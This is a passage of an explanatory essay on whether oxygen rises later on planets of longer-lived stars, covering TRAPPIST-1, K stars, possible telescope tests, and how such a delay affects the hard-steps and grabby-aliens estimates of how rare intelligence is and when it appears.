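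This runaway would start sooner on the simulated planet around TRAPPIST-1. Ultraviolet light below about 2000 Å splits oxygen molecules, which helps make ozone, while longer wavelengths destroy it. The planet receives more of the light that makes ozone than the Earth does, and less of the light that destroys it. In the simulation, the runaway begins when the supply of oxygen is 83% of the losses at the surface, compared with 99% on Earth. If the planet had otherwise shared the Earth's history, its Great Oxidation Event would have come 3.1 billion years ago, 700 million years earlier than ours. *Evolution of Earth-like planetary atmospheres around M-dwarf stars* (2018) reports a similar result for another active red dwarf, AD Leo, where less photosynthesis would be enough to oxygenate a planet's air.

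The two papers disagree because each holds constant what the other varies. Soliz and Welsh assumed that Lyman-alpha light has no effect on the timing, and Jaziri and colleagues assumed that photosynthesis is as productive as on Earth. They also treat the losses differently. Soliz and Welsh scale the Earth's delay, so a weaker source of oxygen delays the rise but doesn't prevent it. In Jaziri and colleagues' model, oxygen is supplied and lost continuously, so it may never build up if the source is too weak.

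Their formulas can be used to roughly combine the two effects. The long-term supply of oxygen comes from the burial of dead organic matter, which would otherwise consume oxygen as it decayed. In the formulas, this supply is now about 1.4 times the losses to gases from the Earth's interior. Soliz and Welsh's best estimate of 3 billion years corresponds to oxygen production at about 23% of its peak. If burial were also at 23% of the Earth's level, the supply would now be only about a third of the losses, far below the 83% at which the runaway begins around TRAPPIST-1, and oxygen would not have risen in 4.5 billion years. So if burial falls in proportion to photosynthesis, the shortage of light outweighs the help from ultraviolet light on this planet.

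### Why TRAPPIST-1 cannot settle Livio's case

Whether oxygen rises more slowly around longer-lived stars depends on which process limits its rise. If the limit is light for photosynthesis, oxygen rises later around cooler stars, which live longer. If it is hydrogen escape or ozone formation, oxygen rises earlier around active cool stars. If it is geology or a biological innovation, the star makes no difference. The answer can also vary with the kind of star. A planet of TRAPPIST-1 receives about 1% as much light for photosynthesis as Earth does, whereas a planet of a mid-K star receives about 70% as much.

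That moderate shortage could matter if light limits photosynthesis. In Jaziri and colleagues' formulas with the Earth's ultraviolet chemistry, cutting photosynthesis and burial to 70% moves the Great Oxidation Event from about 2.1 billion years after the planet forms to about 5 billion. The delay is long because the supply of oxygen only gradually exceeds the losses. But the time until the event grows only about in proportion to the star's lifetime, so the ratio of the two stays near 0.21. If nutrients limit photosynthesis instead, the delay disappears and the ratio falls to about 0.09.

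The ratio reaches 1 between about 0.65 and 0.85 solar masses only in calculations, including Livio's original relation, that count ultraviolet light but ignore most chromospheric emission from small stars. Haqq-Misra's calculation for photosynthetic light gives a weaker trend in the same direction. The present evidence therefore doesn't favour a steep link between the time oxygen takes to rise and a star's lifetime, or a link in either direction. For K stars, it leans against the link Livio proposed.

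### Observations that could decide it

The most direct test would be to look for oxygen or ozone on rocky planets of F, G and K stars whose ages are known. The predictions differ greatly for K stars. Livio's formula implies that no planet of a star below about 0.83 solar masses can yet have 0.1 PAL of oxygen. Lingam and Loeb's formula implies that oxygen first rises lastingly on a planet of a 0.8-solar-mass star after only about 1.3 billion years. Finding abundant oxygen on even one planet of a star below 0.83 solar masses would show that Livio's formula is wrong as it stands, or that planets around similar stars vary widely.

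A planet without oxygen would tell us much less, because it might have no life. Astronomers would need to observe many planets to see whether the share with oxygen grows with age and whether it grows later around longer-lived stars. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA plans to build, could help. *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) addresses how well the telescope could determine when ozone appears on Earth-like planets. *From Anoxic to Oxic Earth* (2026) examines what ANDES, an instrument planned for the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, could detect at different stages of an Earth-like history and around different stars. It also points out that astronomers will observe planets at unknown stages of their geological and biological evolution, which makes any such comparison difficult.

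Ozone is an imperfect measure of oxygen. A 2026 case study of TRAPPIST-1e, *Ultraviolet-Driven Atmospheric Degeneracies Challenge Conventional Biosignature Frameworks for Terrestrial Planets*, shows that the same biological supply of oxygen can produce very different amounts of ozone, depending on the ultraviolet spectrum assumed for the star. If astronomers compared ozone across types of star without measuring the stars' ultraviolet light, they could mistake this effect for a difference in oxygen.

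The James Webb Space Telescope might test the two predictions for TRAPPIST-1e sooner. Jaziri and colleagues estimate that it could detect abundant ozone after the planet has passed in front of its star about 25 times, and detect it more securely after about 50. These figures are optimistic because they leave out distortion from spots on the star. Ozone would count against Soliz and Welsh's conclusion only if the oxygen came from photosynthesis, and Jaziri and colleagues note that the planet's early loss of water could have released enough oxygen to start the runaway without life.

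Haqq-Misra proposed two other tests, which concern the pace of evolution more than oxygen. Astronomers could look for signs of technology, such as industrial gases. If his hypothesis is right, they should find none around stars below about 0.7 solar masses. Biologists could also grow algae under lamps that imitate F, G, K and M stars, and check whether beneficial mutations accumulate more slowly under the redder light. He suggested running the experiment for ten thousand to a hundred thousand generations. An experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* has already covered sixty thousand generations in 25 years.

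## What does the link change in the hard-steps and grabby-aliens models?

Researchers now use Carter's suggestion that evolution had to pass hard steps as a model for estimating how rare intelligence is and when it should appear. The estimates depend strongly on how much time evolution has, and a late rise of oxygen leaves less usable time. If oxygen also rises later around longer-lived stars, as Livio proposed, those stars lose much of the advantage of their longer lifetimes.

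### Why the chance grows as tⁿ

Suppose that a hard step has the same chance of happening every year and takes *a* years on average. Over a period t that is much shorter than *a*, the chance that it happens is about t/a. For n such steps, with average waits a₁ to aₙ, we multiply these chances together. We then divide by n!, the number of orders in which n events can occur, because evolution has to take the steps in one particular order. The chance of completing them all within t is therefore

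P ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 8 if there are three and by 64 if there are six.

Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in a single cell, and each mutation would on average take far longer than a lifetime. Data on when cancers appear have confirmed the power law.

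On the rare planets where all n hard steps succeed, the dates of the steps resemble n points dropped at random on a line. They divide the available time into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average even if some steps are much harder than others. The last gap is the time left after intelligence appears, so we can estimate n by dividing the time intelligence took to appear by the time that remains.

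### How long the Earth will stay habitable

Carter assumed in 1983 that life on Earth could last as long as the Sun. That left about as much time as had already passed, which suggested only one or two hard steps. But most later studies predicted that the brightening Sun would speed up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and that land plants would have too little to survive in about a billion years. If intelligence took 4.4 billion years to evolve and 1 billion remain, the estimate rises to four or five steps.

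*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) lowered the estimated number of hard steps again. Recent data suggest that weathering responds less to temperature than earlier studies assumed. Carbon dioxide would then fall more slowly, and plants would die from heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Dividing 4.4 by 1.86 gives 2.4, or two to three hard steps. Across the paper's full range of assumptions about weathering, plants have anywhere from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years left. The longer estimates also assume that plants can survive at 65 °C. One grass can tolerate that temperature at its roots when it carries a virus-infected fungus.

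A single arrival date gives only a rough estimate of the number of hard steps in any case. If n steps all finish within a window, the chance that they finish within the first fraction f of it is fⁿ. If the window has 1.86 billion years left, we arrived 70% of the way through, and five steps would finish that early 17% of the time. If it has 1 billion years left, a single step would finish as late as we arrived 19% of the time. We also can't infer how rare intelligence is from the number of steps, because even one step can be arbitrarily improbable, as Graham and colleagues point out.

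An oxygen delay also changes the estimated number of hard steps. If the last stage of evolution could begin only when oxygen settled near its present level, that stage took 0.4 billion years, with 1 to 1.86 billion years still available. This suggests less than one hard step in that stage. One step would finish this early 18–29% of the time, but three would all finish this early only about 0.6–2.4% of the time. Earth's history therefore gives little evidence of several hard steps after the rise of oxygen, though it doesn't rule them out.

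### A galaxy-wide cause of delay

Ćirković and colleagues accept Livio's objection and add gamma-ray bursts as a cause of delay that would affect many planets at once. These explosions occur when very massive stars collapse or neutron stars merge. By one estimate they cite, a burst could kill complex life up to about 46,000 light years away. Bursts have become rarer as the Galaxy has aged. If they used to interrupt evolution on most planets, intelligence might be appearing on many planets only now.

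They simulated a million habitable planets over 12 billion years. They randomly drew the time each planet would need to produce intelligence, with every power of ten between 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ years equally likely. The frequency of bursts fell exponentially, with a characteristic time of 5 billion years, and each burst reset evolution on a given planet with probability Q. The number of planets that had produced intelligence grew gradually when Q was small, but in steps separated by plateaus of roughly a billion years when Q was close to 1.

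Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, repeated the experiment with planets of different ages and found long plateaus when Q was 0.99. They said their results roughly agreed with Livio's, but criticised his model for considering only biospheres very similar to the Earth's.

Bursts could explain why intelligence appeared late even if it normally evolves quickly, so they make Carter's short case more plausible. But the simulations don't show that it evolves quickly. In the million-planet version, about a quarter of the planets would produce intelligence within 12 billion years if there were no bursts, because a quarter of the range chosen for evolution times lies below that figure. If the typical time is a trillion years, synchronised interruptions don't make intelligence common. Bursts also strike planets regardless of how long their stars live, so they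 don't provide the link between stellar lifetime and evolution that Livio proposed.

### Slow planets instead of hard steps

The geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues go further in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They cite Livio among the critics of the independence assumption and propose that there were no hard steps. In their view, humans appeared late because the Earth took most of its history to become suitable for them.

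They acknowledge that the record seems to support hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three.

Yet an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out, or the first to make it may have prevented others from doing so. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestors of algae and land plants, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If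 those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have recognised them.

The even spacing could reflect changes in the environment. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53–59% as much oxygen as at sea level today, judging by the highest settlements, and fires in the open air need about 88%. Complex cells needed far less, at most 0.4% by one estimate, and the Earth has had that much since the Great Oxidation Event. The evidence is much weaker for animals, because researchers disagree about how much oxygen the first ones needed and how much there was.

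Mills and colleagues attribute the pace mainly to life and the planet's geology, whereas Livio attributes it to the star. Evidence that small stars don't delay oxygen therefore counts against Livio's model but not theirs.

However, their proposal explains less than Livio's would. If geology sets the pace everywhere, it is still a coincidence that humans became possible so near the end of the Earth's habitable period. They suggest that oxygen may rise faster on other planets. But if it rises faster on most planets, most observers should arrive earlier in their planets' histories than we did, and our late arrival again needs an explanation. If it rises much more slowly on most planets, the rise of oxygen is itself a geological hard step. They accept that this version of the model would survive, and they don't claim to have disproved hard steps.

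### Improbable steps after a delay

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues make the best case for hard steps in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They used the dates of up to four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each takes on average, instead of assuming that the transitions were hard. They began by treating every power of ten for that average as equally likely, from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁹ years.

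As in Carter's argument, the dates are strong evidence against short average transition times but can't rule out long ones. With two transitions, there was a more than 90% probability that the average times were long enough to give intelligence less than a 1% chance of evolving before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. With three or four transitions, that probability was about 99%.

They then tested an oxygen delay, citing Livio's ozone argument as one reason. In this version, vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen was high (dated to 800 million years ago), and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land (340 million years ago). Both transitions then look fairly quick, and short average times become more probable. Very long averages remain possible, because an improbable step can follow a delay just as it can follow the formation of the planet.

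They reported that more than 60% of the probability still fell on average transition times that would give intelligence less than one chance in 10¹². That seems too high for two transitions if neither can take more than 10¹⁹ years on average. A rough recalculation gives about a quarter. But it still puts more than 90% of the probability on average times that would give a planet less than a 1% chance of intelligence, so their main conclusion holds even with the delay.

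Like Carter's dismissal of the middle case, that conclusion depends on how long they allow the average waits to be. With three transitions and no oxygen delay, they would have to cap each average at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of evolving. They think that cap is unreasonably low because some transitions may have required a very rare combination of events. Mills and colleagues would answer that the transitions only look rare. Fossil dates can't settle the disagreement because both views predict that intelligence appears late.

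*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, a later paper that also uses hard steps, still starts from the premise that biological and stellar timescales "ought to be uncorrelated". A link through oxygen would contradict that premise, but it would not shorten the wait for the last steps.

### Why humanity looks early

Under the tⁿ rule, if there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce intelligence. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars, and we seem to have arrived very early.

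Hanson and colleagues calculated how early we are by combining the rule with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilizations should have appeared by now, unless small stars are much less suitable and there are also very few hard steps. Even if no planet lasts longer than 15 billion years, we would be among the first 10% if there are three hard steps.

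In the grabby-aliens model, other civilizations limit how late new ones can appear. "Grabby" civilizations expand fast, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others from arising there. Once they fill the universe, no new civilization can appear in an empty region as we did. Most of the late civilizations that the rule predicts would then never exist, so our date would be ordinary.

The grabby-aliens model has three quantities: how steeply the chance of a civilization rises with time, how common civilizations are, and how fast they expand. The estimate of the first comes from the number of hard steps, and that of the second from treating our own date as typical. The third is inferred to be more than half the speed of light because we see no changed regions in the sky, and grabby civilizations expanding that fast would give us little warning before they arrived. On these estimates,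 such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a similar calculation but predicted that something makes planets of red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligence than the Earth. Hanson and colleagues object that such explanations assume life must follow a path like the Earth's. On a planet covered by ocean, for instance, many of the supposed problems with small stars would hardly matter. The same objection applies to Livio's link, because life in the sea doesn't need an ozone layer.

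### What Livio's delay does to the puzzle

Hanson and colleagues do not cite Livio. They allow for delays in evolution, but only of constant length, and they mention a lack of early ultraviolet light only as one of several possible problems with small stars. The calculations below are new and show what would happen if the delay grew with the star's lifetime.

Livio's formula implies that land life appears after 4 billion years around the Sun and after about 12 billion years around a star that lives 15 billion years, 1.5 times as long as the Sun. This leaves 6 billion usable years for the Sun and 3 billion for the other star. If three hard steps follow, the longer-lived star's chance of producing intelligence is (3/6)³, or about 13%, of the Sun's. The table compares this result with those from other assumptions.

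| When oxygen rises | Chance for the longer-lived star (Sun = 1) |
|---|---|
| No delay around either star | 3.4 |
| After 4 billion years around both stars | 6.2 |
| By Livio's formula, with all three steps after it | 0.13 |
| By Livio's formula, with only the last step after it | 1.8 |

The link can reverse the advantage of long-lived stars only if most of the hard steps have to wait for oxygen. On Earth, life and complex cells appeared long before the land was safe, so the last row is probably closer to what happened here.

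The link still weakens the earliness puzzle in that case, because no star that lives longer than about 17 billion years would have land life. If we add Livio's delay to Hanson and colleagues' formula and use their middle values for star formation, about 11% of civilizations appear before today when three steps follow the delay, and about 7% when six do. If the delay holds back only the last of three steps, the figure is about 5%. We would still be early, but not so early that we would need expanding civilizations to explain it.

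A delay of the same length around every star, followed by hard steps, would not have this effect, because long-lived stars would keep nearly all of their extra time. If there are no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues propose, the puzzle is mild to begin with. For example, if intelligence appeared on every suitable planet after 4.5 billion years, about a fifth of all civilizations would already have appeared, given the same values for star formation.

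These figures assume that planets stay habitable until their stars die. If planets instead become uninhabitable after about 60% of their star's lifetime, as the Earth may, the planet of the longer-lived star does so after 9 billion years, before land life can appear. The link would then limit civilizations to stars that live no more than about 1.3 times as long as the Sun.

The figures also assume that oxygen rises later around longer-lived stars, but the evidence for K stars doesn't favour this. If Lingam and Loeb are right that it rises earlier, the puzzle gets worse. By their estimates, a star of 0.8 solar masses would have nearly nine times the Sun's chance of producing intelligence through three later steps, compared with about five times if there were no wait for oxygen around either star.

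The link changes how likely intelligence is around one star compared with another, but it does not change the average time each hard step takes. It does not make intelligence common in any version of the models. If each of three steps takes a trillion years on average, a planet with 10 billion usable years has about one chance in 6 million of completing them all. A delay of 4 billion years reduces that to about one in 28 million.
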